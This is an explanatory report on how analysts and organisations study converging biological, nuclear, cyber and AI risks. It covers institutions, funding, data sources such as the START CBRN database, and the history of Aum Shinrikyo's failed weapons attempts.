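# How biodefense analysts study combined biological, nuclear and emerging-technology risks

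## What it means for biological, nuclear and technological risks to converge

Biodefense is policy and preparation against biological attacks and, in wider usage, accidents and natural outbreaks. Some biodefense analysts study biological weapons together with nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence (AI) and other technologies, because one of these can make another easier to misuse or turn one crisis into two. They call this convergence. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are usually abbreviated as CBRN. Many American writers use "weapons of mass destruction", or WMD, for much the same group.

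In Goldsmith's August 2026 interview, *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI*, the White House homeland security adviser from 2021 to 2025 described a hostile state that is about to launch a major military campaign. It secretly inoculates its own population and releases a disease in the United States, hoping to spread panic and keep American forces from deploying. If both countries also had nuclear weapons, American nuclear planners would watch the rival's missiles and submarines while doctors asked how to treat an unfamiliar illness. Neither group would normally ask whether the illness was the start of a war, and leaders might have to act before anyone knew. A natural outbreak that began the same week could look much the same at first.

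That uncertainty is one reason analysts care so much about attribution, the work of finding out who or what caused an event. The Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (CGSR, 2026) noted in its summary of a biosecurity workshop a widespread expectation that attackers would use biological agents covertly. A threat to retaliate does little to deter an attacker if the victim cannot tell who was responsible, or whether there was an attack at all.

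### Two meanings of convergence

Convergence here means that two or more technologies or dangers interact, making their combined risk higher or lower than studying each separately would suggest. For example, AI that helps someone design a harmful agent may also help investigators trace one. Such AI is called dual-use because it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes.

*BIO PLUS X*, a 2019 study by Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found no agreed definition of technological convergence. Some writers used the term for several technologies merging into a new discipline, and others for a new way of doing science. The study treats convergence as a spectrum. Chemistry and biology are far along it because they already overlap heavily, while three-dimensional printing and biology overlap only in particular applications, such as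 printing living tissue. The spectrum describes how close two technologies have come, not how much danger results.

*AI Convergence*, an undated policy page from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, divides convergence risks into "convergence by technology" and "convergence by security environment". It doesn't define either phrase. It then lists three areas of concern (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and nuclear weapons) without assigning any of them to either category.

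Convergence by technology plausibly means that one technology makes another easier to misuse. The relevant measure is then uplift, the ability a tool adds to what someone could do without it. Convergence by security environment would mean that two dangers affect each other because they involve the same governments, rivalries and warning systems, even if they share no technology.

Simple probability makes the second idea more exact. In an invented example, a serious outbreak has a 10 per cent chance of occurring in a given year and a nuclear crisis has a 2 per cent chance. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both in one year is 0.10 × 0.02, or 0.2 per cent. If an outbreak raises the chance of a nuclear crisis that year to 6 per cent, the chance of both is 0.6 per cent, three times as high. An analyst who studied only one of the dangers could estimate its yearly probability correctly and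 still miss this link. One event can also worsen the harm from the other, since hospitals already full of outbreak patients would cope worse with the wounded from a war.

The Institute's nuclear examples show why it is hard to assign whole fields to one meaning or the other. It warns that AI could enter the procedures for commanding nuclear forces, that better AI surveillance could weaken deterrence, and that AI-generated disinformation could drive escalation. Better surveillance is a technological change, but it affects the security environment by changing what a rival fears, not by helping anyone build or steal a weapon. The two meanings therefore describe pathways to harm better than they describe fields, and one pair of fields can contain both pathways. The pathways also tend to call for different remedies. Restricting access to a tool may reduce its misuse, but it does little to help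 when two governments misread an outbreak.

### The combinations that analysts study

AI and biology receive the most attention, judging by what was published in late summer 2026. In August, RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, published nine measures against AI-enabled biological attack. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) quoted the lead author, Steph Guerra, as saying that AI capabilities in biology were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Two weeks later, *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) argued for layered defences now that scientists had used AI to produce novel viruses. Sherwood-Randall said in the interview with Goldsmith that the researchers, at Stanford and the Arc Institute, had made 16 viable, previously unseen viruses.

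Work on AI and nuclear weapons focuses more on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces, than on building a bomb. In *A Critical Juncture*, a memo for the G7-led partnership against the spread of CBRN weapons, Vestergaard (2025) warned that opaque AI in nuclear weapons systems could make miscalculation and escalation more likely. Vestergaard also listed civilian uses of AI, such as predicting when equipment in nuclear material production will need maintenance. A ban on all uses of AI with nuclear technology would prohibit those too.

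Cyber operations overlap with both biological and nuclear threats. NTI (2025), a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, calls digital attacks that corrupt biological work "cyber-biothreats". Sherwood-Randall's example is a hacker who tampers with drug manufacturing so that medicines become unreliable or harmful. For nuclear weapons, Bajema (2019), in *Countering WMD in the Digital Age*, pointed to two equipment failures. In June 1980 a defective 46-cent computer chip caused American warning computers to show a Soviet nuclear attack, and in 2010 a hardware fault cut communication with 50 nuclear missiles for more than an hour. No enemy caused either failure, but Bajema argued that one who tampered with the supply of parts might produce the same effects on purpose, and during a crisis.

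The literature on biology and nuclear weapons together, the pair in the opening example, is much thinner. Pilch and Pomper (2020) discussed the pair in *Asia-Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence in the Pandemic Era*. More recently, *Biodeterrence in an Era of Convergent Threats*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, extended the idea of deterring biological attack to other weapons that injure the body, including radiological and nuclear ones. In an NTI essay collection on incentives, the editors called the discussion of how to dissuade states from developing biological weapons "underdeveloped" and contrasted it with the broad literature on nuclear deterrence.

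Part of the gap comes from how people have categorized combined risks. The Future of Life Institute includes AI in every pair. So does the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which grew out of workshops, attended by more than 300 people, on AI and biosecurity, AI and cyber operations, AI and nuclear risk, and AI in the military. The Future of Life Institute funded that project, so the two schemes are not independent. An outbreak during a nuclear standoff has no obvious place in a scheme of this kind unless AI is involved.

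### Why the fields grew up apart

For most of the nuclear age, it made sense to keep these subjects separate. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each danger had its own institutions and treaties, and the technologies were comparatively well understood and physically bounded. *WMD in the Digital Age* (Bajema, 2018) adds that most of the technology behind weapons of mass destruction matured during the Cold War, before digital networks, and that treaties and export controls then made most governments less interested in developing it further. Officials could therefore treat the weapons as a physical problem, separate from computing.

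Nuclear weapons fit that arrangement best. The main obstacle to building one is producing material that can sustain a nuclear explosion, which takes raw materials, large facilities, time, and a great deal of money and electricity. Inspectors and intelligence agencies can look for all of these. Bajema thinks digitisation is unlikely to change the physical requirements, however far it goes. Digital files may help with some parts but cannot replace the material.

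Many biological agents can reproduce, so a small quantity can grow into a large one, and counting stocks does little to help control them. A Hoover Institution paper on biosecurity illustrates the contrast with nuclear weapons through a 1966 accident in which the US military mistakenly dropped four hydrogen bombs on Spain. One was missing for nearly four months before it was recovered from the Mediterranean. Unlike a lost bomb, a self-reproducing weapon could multiply and do harm far from where it escaped.

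The other difference is that knowledge and skill matter more than any scarce ingredient. Scientists can store a pathogen's genetic sequence as data and send it anywhere, and in 2002 a team rebuilt the polio virus by chemical synthesis. But Brockmann and colleagues stressed that turning a sequence into a working virus is hard, that producing it in quantity is harder, and that most terrorist groups lack the expertise. Much of that expertise is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. Needing this skill is a real barrier, but it is difficult for governments to control because it cannot be locked away and is also used to make vaccines. The NTI collection concentrates on incentives because its editors expect that it will be hard to stop a well-funded state by controlling materials or knowledge.

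Analysts can study how risks interact without assuming that the risks are alike. Bajema placed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, in that order, on a line from physical to digital. Bajema wanted the US government to stop treating cyber threats separately from CBRN weapons, and biotechnology separately from biological weapons. But Bajema also wanted it to stop grouping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a single problem, because digitisation was making them less alike.

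### Biological risk beside nuclear and cyber risk

In August 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report by a team led by Sherwood-Randall. The report concludes that biological risk increasingly resembles a cross between nuclear risk and cyber risk, though it differs from both. The team calls the underlying trend bioconvergence, meaning the coming together of biology, AI, bioengineering and digital infrastructure.

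Biological risk resembles nuclear risk in the scale of its worst outcomes. It resembles cyber risk in how many people may gain access to the means of causing harm. The comparison below draws on Sherwood-Randall, Bajema, Brockmann and colleagues, the Hoover Institution paper and the Federation of American Scientists.

| | Nuclear | Biological | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main obstacle for an attacker | Producing weapons-usable material | Expertise in making and delivering a working agent | The target's defences, which are often weak |
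| Spread after use | Outward from the point of detonation | Some agents reproduce and travel with their hosts | Some malicious software copies itself across networks |
| Innocent events that could look like an attack | A false alarm from faulty equipment | A natural outbreak or a laboratory accident | A hardware or software fault |
| Access to the means | A small number of states | States, and potentially smaller groups as tools improve | States, criminals and individuals |

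NotPetya, a well-known cyber example, was malicious software that spread automatically between connected systems and did damage far beyond its original target. A contagious agent could do the same, but the harm to people would be harder to undo than damage to computers, which engineers can repair or replace. Unlike nuclear and cyber threats, dangerous pathogens also arise in nature.

Another difference from the nuclear case, according to Sherwood-Randall, is that private companies build many of the tools that create biological risk and also make the tests, drugs and vaccines that reduce it. Rules strict enough to eliminate the risk might also stop companies from making these defences. The Belfer team therefore doubts that the two classic forms of deterrence, making an attack fail and threatening punishment, are enough by themselves. Its alternative, "deterrence by resilience", adds early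 detection, fast attribution and quick recovery, so that an attacker expects to gain little. This seems more likely to deter governments than individuals. Sherwood-Randall concedes that lone attackers are harder to deter, and sees this as a reason to prepare to respond.

### From 3D printers to AI

The present focus on AI is fairly recent. In 2016 the WMD Center at the National Defense University began a multi-year study called Emergence and Convergence, under Natasha Bajema and Diane DiEuliis. At its workshop that October, about 100 people from government, universities, industry and nonprofits discussed five technologies: 3D printing, advanced robotics, nanotechnology, nuclear technology and synthetic biology, a list that did not include AI. *Emergence and Convergence* (Bajema 2018) reports that the Center also surveyed specialists over the second half of 2016.

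By October 2018 Bajema had reduced the findings to three trends: digitisation, convergence and democratisation, in which small groups gain abilities once confined to large institutions. The argument now included AI, mainly as a way to analyse large amounts of data. Bajema acknowledged that there were "currently few direct links" between the new technologies and CBRN weapons, and based the case on where developments seemed to be heading.

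SIPRI's study, published five months later, gave AI as much attention as 3D printing and robotics. Brockmann and colleagues thought all three could help with some steps towards a biological weapon, but warned against exaggerating the effect while a lack of expertise still held back most actors. They were somewhat reassured that cloud laboratories, where robots carry out experiments ordered over the internet, required customers to have a formal tie to a company or university. Seven years later, Sherwood-Randall worries about a cloud laboratory filling an order from an AI agent with no human involved.

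Some recent forecasts quickly became outdated. In July 2025 Vestergaard suggested that AI systems able to set and pursue their own goals might be a decade away. In August 2026 Owens reported that Guerra's team at RAND was already examining how AI agents lower the expertise that biological work requires. The same week Anthropic, an AI company, announced that its Claude model had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, a step in drug development, and that it was withholding such research abilities from general users of its most capable model. SIPRI's warning about expertise was sound in 2019, but it is not enough to determine how high the barrier is now.

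Some analysts criticise the shift. In *Possible Is Not Plausible* (2026), April Arnold, who has spent 15 years on American arms control programmes, and Al Mauroni, a veteran of military chemical and biological defence, call "the convergence of artificial intelligence and biotech" a vague bumper-sticker phrase. They complain that imagined AI-enabled weapons get the headlines while Russia uses a chemical agent in Ukraine and the Chinese military rethinks biological warfare. They allow that the newer worries may be valid, but fear that the same money will have to cover a longer list of possible weapons, weakening the defences already in use. They also note that the National Defense University has since cut back the centre where the convergence study began.

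The complaint about vagueness has merit, and analysts can answer it by specifying which technology or danger changes which other one, how, and for whom. The complaint about priorities is harder to answer, because even a clearly described interaction may be too unlikely to justify the spending.

The evidence on how these risks combine is uneven. Records of past weapons programmes, attacks and accidents describe real events, but these events are few and almost all predate current AI. Risk models, many of which multiply threat, vulnerability and consequence, require analysts to state their assumptions, which may still be wrong. Where data are lacking, analysts survey experts for their judgements. Trials of AI systems can measure how much the systems improve people's performance on particular tasks, but they don't measure the chance of an attack. No one can run a trial of an outbreak during a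 nuclear standoff, so analysts study that possibility through strategic reasoning and exercises in which officials and specialists work through an invented crisis.

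## The organisations that study combined risks

Researchers at American nonprofits, universities and government-funded laboratories do much of the work on combined risks, and they usually spend the rest of their time on one kind of weapon. The Converging Risks Lab in Washington is unusual in studying only combined risks. It started with climate change and nuclear affairs, moved on to the loss of forests and wildlife, and now works mainly on AI. It has mostly left biological weapons to a sister centre.

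### The Converging Risks Lab

The Lab belongs to the Council on Strategic Risks, a nonprofit security institute founded in 2017. *Program areas at The Council on Strategic Risks*, an entry in Cause IQ's directory of American nonprofits, describes the Council's three parts at an early stage. The Center for Climate and Security would study climate change as a security threat. The Janne E. Nolan Center on Strategic Weapons would seek ways to reduce nuclear, biological and chemical dangers. The Lab would bring together experts from the other two, and from outside, to work on risks that spanned their fields. It had one project at the time, on climate, nuclear and security affairs.

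The Center for Climate and Security began the project in 2016, before the Council existed, and recruited a working group from defence, diplomacy, business, academia, journalism and international organisations. The group published a framework in November 2017, a second report in May 2018, and a paper in March 2019 on climate trends in countries capable of making nuclear weapons.

Some of its examples fit the idea of convergence better than others. In Jordan, climate change and the arrival of refugees were worsening a water shortage. This pushed the government towards nuclear energy, which has its own risks, because it wanted reactors partly to run desalination plants. The plans drew protests. Bangladesh was building reactors with Russian help while it coped with rising seas and a growing terrorist threat. Dealing with these problems at the same time may well have strained the government, but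 the timing alone does not show that any of them made another worse.

In January 2020 the Council chose Christine Parthemore, who managed the Lab's founding project, as its chief executive. She was also director of the Nolan Center, the Council's weapons centre, at the time, according to the Center for Climate and Security's *Christine Parthemore Chosen as New CEO of the Council on Strategic Risks* (2020). The two previous chief executives became directors of research across all three institutes. The Council is small, so the same people can easily hold more than one role.

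The Lab's next large subject was ecological security, the study of how damage to the natural world affects political stability and conflict. Rod Schoonover joined to head the programme, and complained in a post in the Center for Climate and Security's *Tag Archives* that the field had surprisingly little comprehensive analysis. The Lab then published *The Security Threat That Binds Us*, with support from the Natural Security Campaign. The Wildlife Conservation Society's *Top Security Experts Identify Ecological Disruption as a Major Security Threat* summarised its argument that strains on water, food, forests, fisheries and wildlife were adding to conflict and raising the risk of future pandemics. This was probably the closest the Lab came to biodefense in its wider sense.

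Ecological security later moved to the climate centre. Staff announcements in the Center for Climate and Security's *Tag Archives* record that Andrea Rezzonico left the Lab's deputy directorship to lead the subject there. Yong-Bee Lim came from the Nolan Center to replace Rezzonico, and Lily Boland joined the Lab to work on forecasting tools and the long-term consequences of using nuclear weapons. The transfer seems to have lasted, since the climate centre's *Call for Applications* (2026) shows that it was recruiting for a fellowship in climate and ecological security in August 2026.

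Natasha Bajema, who had earlier helped run the National Defense University's convergence study, directed the Lab for part of this period. Her current staff profile at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, titled *Senior Research Associate and Co-Editor, Nonproliferation Review*, mentions three lines of work at the Lab, none of them about biology: new technologies and nuclear decision-making, nuclear energy and climate change, and the long-term effects of nuclear use.

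Caroline Baxter, the present director, came to the Council in 2024 from the Pentagon, where she was responsible for policy on military education and training. She first joined the Center for Climate and Security, and by October 2025 she held jobs at both the Center and the Lab. The Center's *CCS and CRL Personnel Update* (2025) announced that she would also spend six months at a NATO centre studying how climate change affects military operations. At the Lab, she directs work on AI and national security and on AI's effects on human cognition, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Director, Converging Risks Lab*. The work on cognition includes studying whether people who rely on an AI system's advice still exercise their own judgement. A Council researcher was working on that question in 2026 on a fellowship from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), whose *2026 AI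 Policy Fellows* describes the aim as AI that usually supports human judgement and does not replace it.

The Lab's AI work includes a fellowship run with the Future of Life Institute, part of a wider effort that the partners call the AGI and National Security Convergence Project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people across most intellectual work. *AI & National Security Convergence Fellowship*, a copy of the call for applicants on the careers site MyCVCreator, describes the programme. It ran from November 2025 to July 2026 for American citizens with roughly ten or more years of experience, who did not need to know much about AI beforehand. Fellows attended six 90-minute classes with set reading and guest speakers, and did one scenario exercise before the classes and another after. The programme was due to end with a day of matrix games on escalation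 involving superintelligence and military AI. In a matrix game, players propose actions and argue over what would happen next.

The fellowship is more training than research. The Council hoped the fellows would become "a community of practice", and the main result may be a few dozen officials and analysts who know whom to contact. Holding one exercise before the classes and another after could also show whether the teaching changed anyone's decisions, though the Council did not promise to measure that. It sought experience in fields including arms control, verification, diplomacy, counterterrorism and homeland security, but did not mention biology.

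In a separate ten-month fellowship, one AI specialist and one nuclear specialist work on a joint report. The Council publishes the results with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab.

Biosecurity stayed with the Nolan Center, which added staff in the same round of hiring that brought in Baxter. The Center for Climate and Security's *CSR Announces New Staff* (2024) announced that Christopher East, who had been responsible for developing Britain's 2023 biological security strategy, would lead international biosecurity work and that Kyle Wilgus would analyse biological threats and follow policy. The Nolan Center is therefore the best starting point for the Council's analysis of biological weapons, though the work is easily credited to the Lab because both units belong to the Council and Lim was deputy director of each in turn.

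### Eighteen months of workshops

Lim later led a much larger effort, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) project on AI and global risk that produced *Converging Risks*. Scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded FAS in November 1945. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) announced the end of the 18-month project on 20 May 2026, at a gala in Washington's International Spy Museum.

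The Federation of American Scientists ran the project mainly by bringing specialists together and writing up their discussions. It held six roundtables and gave six briefings to policymakers and their offices, and several hundred people took part in the project. The organisers thought that nuclear, biological, cyber and AI specialists were each examining AI without a common framework or even a common language. They wanted a clearer account of how AI changes risk in each field, and did not ask participants to reach consensus. They arranged the final report around threat, vulnerability and consequence.

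The published papers mostly keep to single fields. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* (2025) lists six workshop memos. The first, in June 2025, covered AI in nuclear command, control and communications. By March 2026, the project had added memos on military integration, biological risks, AGI, cyber operations and nuclear risks. Only the sixth roundtable covered several fields together, and it has no memo of its own. The project therefore produced more on how AI affects each risk than on how the risks affect one another.

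FAS published the names of 64 participants who agreed to be identified, about a fifth of those who attended. Seven were from RAND and four from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The list also includes people from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the funder Longview Philanthropy. FAS reported that leading AI companies took part, but nobody on the list works for one. The closest is Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for those companies, who received an award from FAS at the same gala. People from companies and government may be more reluctant to be named, so the list is a poor guide to who influenced the discussions. It does show that many of the same institutions meet each other in this field.

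### Other centres and their methods

Bajema now works at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California. The Center approaches AI from the study of how weapons spread and how treaties restrain them, and it has held a seminar on AI and weapons of mass destruction that drew on its industry contacts. In April 2026 it organised a conference at nearby Asilomar, a familiar symbol of scientists regulating themselves because biologists met there in 1975 to agree on precautions for early genetic engineering.

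The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which former senator Sam Nunn and broadcaster Ted Turner founded in 2001, began with nuclear dangers and now has a large biological programme. Some of its work on convergence applies ideas from one field to the other. *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, its essay collection on incentives edited by Paxton (2024), draws comparisons with nuclear deterrence. Such comparisons can be useful even if an outbreak and a nuclear crisis never happen together.

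RAND and Livermore's Center for Global Security Research (CGSR) are closer to government. RAND is a nonprofit, but its main clients are federal departments, and it runs research centres for the defence and homeland security departments. CGSR is part of a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. It holds workshops for officials, military officers and scholars and publishes summaries of the discussions, usually without identifying who said what. This makes it easier for officials to speak frankly, but it also makes the evidence hard to weigh, because outsiders can't tell whether a widespread expectation came from intelligence analysts or from people repeating each other.

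Harvard's Belfer Center, where Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall's team wrote on deterrence by resilience, also produced *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. The paper assumes that such an attack has already happened and examines which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could have contributed to it. It ends with two invented scenarios and nine predictions that events could prove wrong, which gives critics more definite claims to test than most publications on convergence do. Because the paper assumes the attack from the outset, its method can help find weak points but can't estimate how probable the attack is.

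European work has stayed closer to laboratory science. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical dangers, has held workshops called Spiez CONVERGENCE about every two years since 2014. Chemists and biologists describe new developments, and arms control specialists consider what these might mean for the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. At the workshops, "convergence" mostly means the merging of chemistry and biology, which can leave a substance or method without a clear place under either treaty. The meetings can also prompt new research. An invitation to speak at the 2021 workshop led scientists at a small American drug-discovery company to consider, for the first time by their own account, how someone might misuse their software.

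### Government research on unconventional weapons

Nonprofits depend on government for data, trained people and an audience, so cuts to official research centres affect them too. Arnold and Mauroni reported cuts to the National Defense University centre that produced the convergence study, but the university did not close it. The centre, now called the Center for Strategic Deterrence and Weapons of Mass Destruction Studies, still has fellows working on deterrence, disruptive technology and countering weapons of mass destruction. It published a framework for deterring biological weapons in March 2026 and now lists DiEuliis as an expert consultant. Its old name was the Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction. The new name puts deterrence first, which may reflect a change of priorities, although the name alone is weak evidence of one.

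The Pentagon also remains involved in the subject. *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout* (Tune, 2026) describes a meeting of more than 100 senior leaders on the new framework, hosted by the National Defense University and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that works against unconventional weapons. Kadlec, the main speaker, is the assistant secretary for nuclear deterrence and for chemical and biological defence policy and programmes. Parthemore once advised the holder of a similar post, whose office managed more than $3 billion a year and directed the council that coordinates American nuclear weapons work.

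A single official in charge of nuclear, chemical and biological matters has the authority to ask how they interact, but nobody may do so, because the three can have separate budgets and specialists even within one office. Losing a small research centre could therefore matter more than its size suggests. A university centre inside the defence department can keep the same people on a subject for years, and some of them can see secret material. A nonprofit that funds a fellow with a one-year grant would struggle to provide the same continuity and access.

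### What funders choose to support

The MacArthur Foundation was an important funder of work on the Lab's first subject, the link between nuclear power and climate change. Its *nuclear hopes and fears in a carbon constrained world* lists the Council on Strategic Risks, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Stimson Center among the groups that received exploratory grants on the subject, which was one of four priorities in the foundation's last round of nuclear grants. The foundation made the final grants in 2022 and, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*, expected all the projects to finish in 2024.

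Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated that the departure would leave the nuclear field short by about $5 million a year after 2023, even counting new funders such as Longview. Toma also argued that large, multi-year grants allow groups to try new approaches, while small, restricted ones do not. This matters particularly for work on convergence, which takes longer to set up because specialists from two fields must first learn enough of each other's subject to disagree usefully.

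The newer money often comes from funders interested in AI. Matthew Gentzel makes grants on nuclear weapons policy at Longview, and about half of his grantmaking budget goes to nuclear risks that involve AI and other emerging technologies, according to *Matthew Gentzel*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The Future of Life Institute argues that AI is uniquely able to amplify the risks of other technologies. It paid for the FAS project and is the Lab's partner in the fellowship. It also supported *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of national security professionals that the Institute for Security and Technology announced in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). Because the same organisation backed all three projects, they are not separate signs that security experts were turning to AI.

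None of this shows that a funder dictated a finding. FAS stated that the views in its report were those of its authors, and the report gives space to people who think AI is overhyped. But most of its analysis assumes either that AI is powerful but manageable or that AI systems will become increasingly autonomous, because FAS considered global risks easiest to see from those two positions. That is a reasonable way to study how AI might cause serious harm, but it can't settle whether AI deserves priority over older weapons, which is the point Arnold and Mauroni dispute.

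The Lab shifted its focus from climate to AI as funding shifted the same way. The timing suggests that funders influenced the Lab but doesn't prove it. AI systems improved greatly in those years, so a group that looks for new combinations of risks would have had good reason to study them whatever its funders wanted. Longview is a partial exception to the pattern, because it paid for Paxton's collection on deterring biological weapons. Comparing rejected proposals with accepted ones would be a better test, but foundations rarely publish the rejected ones.

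### Careers that cross the field

The same few people have spread the idea of convergence by changing jobs between organisations. The information below about their moves comes from the staff pages of the Council, the Center for Nonproliferation Studies and the Federation of American Scientists.

| | Before the Council on Strategic Risks | At the Council | Afterwards or alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
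| Natasha Bajema | National Defense University, Pentagon, National Nuclear Security Administration | Director of the Lab | James Martin Center |
| Yong-Bee Lim | National Defense University, Livermore's CGSR, US health department | Deputy director of the Nolan Center, then of the Lab | Led the FAS project, has since left that post |
| Caroline Baxter | RAND, Pentagon | Climate adviser, then also director of the Lab | Fellowship at a NATO climate centre |
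| Christine Parthemore | Center for a New American Security, Pentagon | Chief executive, Nolan Center director and manager of the climate and nuclear project (2020) | Teaching at Johns Hopkins University |

Such careers are useful because very few people know both how a nuclear crisis unfolds and how investigators trace an outbreak. Someone who has worked in several offices can also notice a connection that people in any one office would miss. Lim, for instance, has a doctorate in biodefense and later worked on AI, robotics and 3D printing.

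However, agreement between organisations can look more impressive than it is. If the National Defense University, the Lab and FAS all describe the problem in similar terms, that may be partly because Lim worked at all three. All four people in the table also worked for the US defence department or its university. That background probably leads them to favour questions about deterrence, military decisions and state rivals over, for example, how a hospital in a poor country would cope with a deliberate outbreak.

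### Secret and private data

Governments keep secret most of what they know about foreign biological weapons programmes and many details of their own defences. Staff at RAND and Livermore with clearance can work on classified projects, but most published research from the nonprofits relies on open sources. Government employees face limits even at outside meetings. For example, a State Department officer on the FAS list took part in a personal capacity.

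Secrecy hinders the study of some weapons more than others. FAS has long published estimates of the world's nuclear arsenals without access to secrets, because missile silos, submarines and bomber bases are large enough for satellites to photograph. A biological programme can fit inside an ordinary laboratory, so outside analysts know much less about the biological half of a combined biological and nuclear crisis. This gives them more reason to choose subjects they can examine directly, such as a public AI model, and may explain some of the attention AI receives. Biosecurity researchers also withhold details that could help an attacker, which is sensible but leaves other scholars with less to check.

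Secrecy can also distort official judgements. Fewer people read a classified estimate, and a specialist who would spot a mistake in it may not be cleared to see it. During an unfamiliar outbreak, the doctors treating patients might have the most useful evidence but not know what intelligence analysts suspect.

AI companies also hold private evidence about how their systems perform in dangerous fields and how people try to misuse them. Outside researchers can test models that are on sale, but they can't see usage records or unreleased versions. FAS wants government agencies to have their own technical staff and trusted channels to the developers, so they can judge claims about AI without relying entirely on the companies' assurances.

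## What past programmes, attacks and accidents show

Anyone can examine the public record of past weapons programmes, attacks and laboratory accidents without a security clearance or a company's permission. But few of its cases involve more than one kind of weapon.

Accidents are frequent but usually do limited harm. Sudarshan and Hersman (2026), in *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, call them a persistent and well-documented problem in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat while American officials suspected a weapons programme, and the accident became a dispute between two nuclear powers. Sudarshan and Hersman think accidents may become more common as AI brings newcomers into advanced biology. They want a central registry of incidents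 and near misses, which would also help analysts estimate how often things go wrong for a given amount of work.

### Counting attacks by groups and individuals

The largest public record of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attempts by non-state groups comes from the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START) at the University of Maryland. Binder and Ackerman (2021) introduced an early version with 517 events and complained that most scholarship on CBRN terrorism was either theory or a close study of a few famous cases. According to START's *Violent Non-State Actor Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear (CBRN) Data Portal*, the compilers of most older lists treated every source as equally reliable and made little effort to confirm that an event had happened.

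The Maryland researchers work only from public material and do not interview investigators. They code each event on 106 variables, including place, date, motive, weapon and casualties. They include attacks as well as plots that the plotters abandoned or the police stopped. The motive must be at least possibly ideological, so a smaller pilot database covers ordinary crimes.

Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counted 593 events in 65 countries from 1990 to mid-2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. Chemical agents featured in 83.5 per cent of these 284 and biological agents in 9.9 per cent (28). About half of all the biological events, plots included, involved toxins, which are poisons that come from living things but cannot reproduce. The last biological attack with anything other than a toxin was in 2011, and the last radiological attack was in 2009. The nuclear entries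 are all attempts to acquire material.

The attacks are known to have killed 546 people. Only 65 attacks, about 23 per cent, are known to have killed anyone, although Binder's summary gives 31.3 per cent. Binder counts at least 5,845 injuries for the whole period, while Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, gives more than 5,500 for the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. Either the Tokyo attack accounts for nearly all the injuries in the database or the two sources define an injury differently.

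In 51 events the plotters considered both chemical and biological agents, which is the closest the database comes to a count of combined threats. They seem mostly to have been choosing between weapons rather than using one to assist the other. Plotters are known to have abandoned 32 plots, and 12 of these led to a later plot with conventional weapons. Making one weapon harder to get can raise the risk from another, a form of convergence that writers on AI rarely discuss.

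At least 43 per cent of the attacks happened in or around an active insurgency, and one organisation or its successor was behind each of the busiest periods. Most of the attackers had little technical skill, but some still killed people. START's separate database of individuals includes 12 people whose plots each killed five or more, for a total of 203 deaths. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Every biological case in the pilot database of crimes involved a toxin, so these killings are a poor guide to how hard it is to grow and spread a living agent.

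The figures also depend on what each country makes public. The United States accounts for about a fifth of the events and a third of the individuals, probably because its courts are relatively open. China accounts for 24 events, 22 of which its government attributed to a single group in 1998.

The US Defense Department funded the recent work. Arnold and Mauroni report that government funding stopped in 2024 and that the team still collects data but can no longer afford to maintain the database. Binder's figures end in June 2024, so the public record thins out just as any effect of AI on real plots would begin to appear. Arnold and Mauroni suggest that private companies interested in reducing risk could pay for the database.

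### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, pursued chemical, biological and nuclear weapons within a few years. It grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. The best account of its weapons work is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, summarises its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

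The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, had long predicted an apocalypse. After the cult spent millions of dollars on the 1990 parliamentary elections and won almost no votes, he decided to hasten it. That year members drove around Tokyo and two American naval bases spraying a liquid they believed contained a deadly toxin, but nobody fell ill. In the autumn police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, which the police did not know existed.

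Aum resumed its biological work in 1992 and tried to spread anthrax the following year. Neighbours complained about the smell, and police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack two years later. Again, no one is known to have been harmed, not even members who accidentally breathed in the material. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a strain that could cause the disease. Even with one, it would probably have failed later because its production and spraying were crude.

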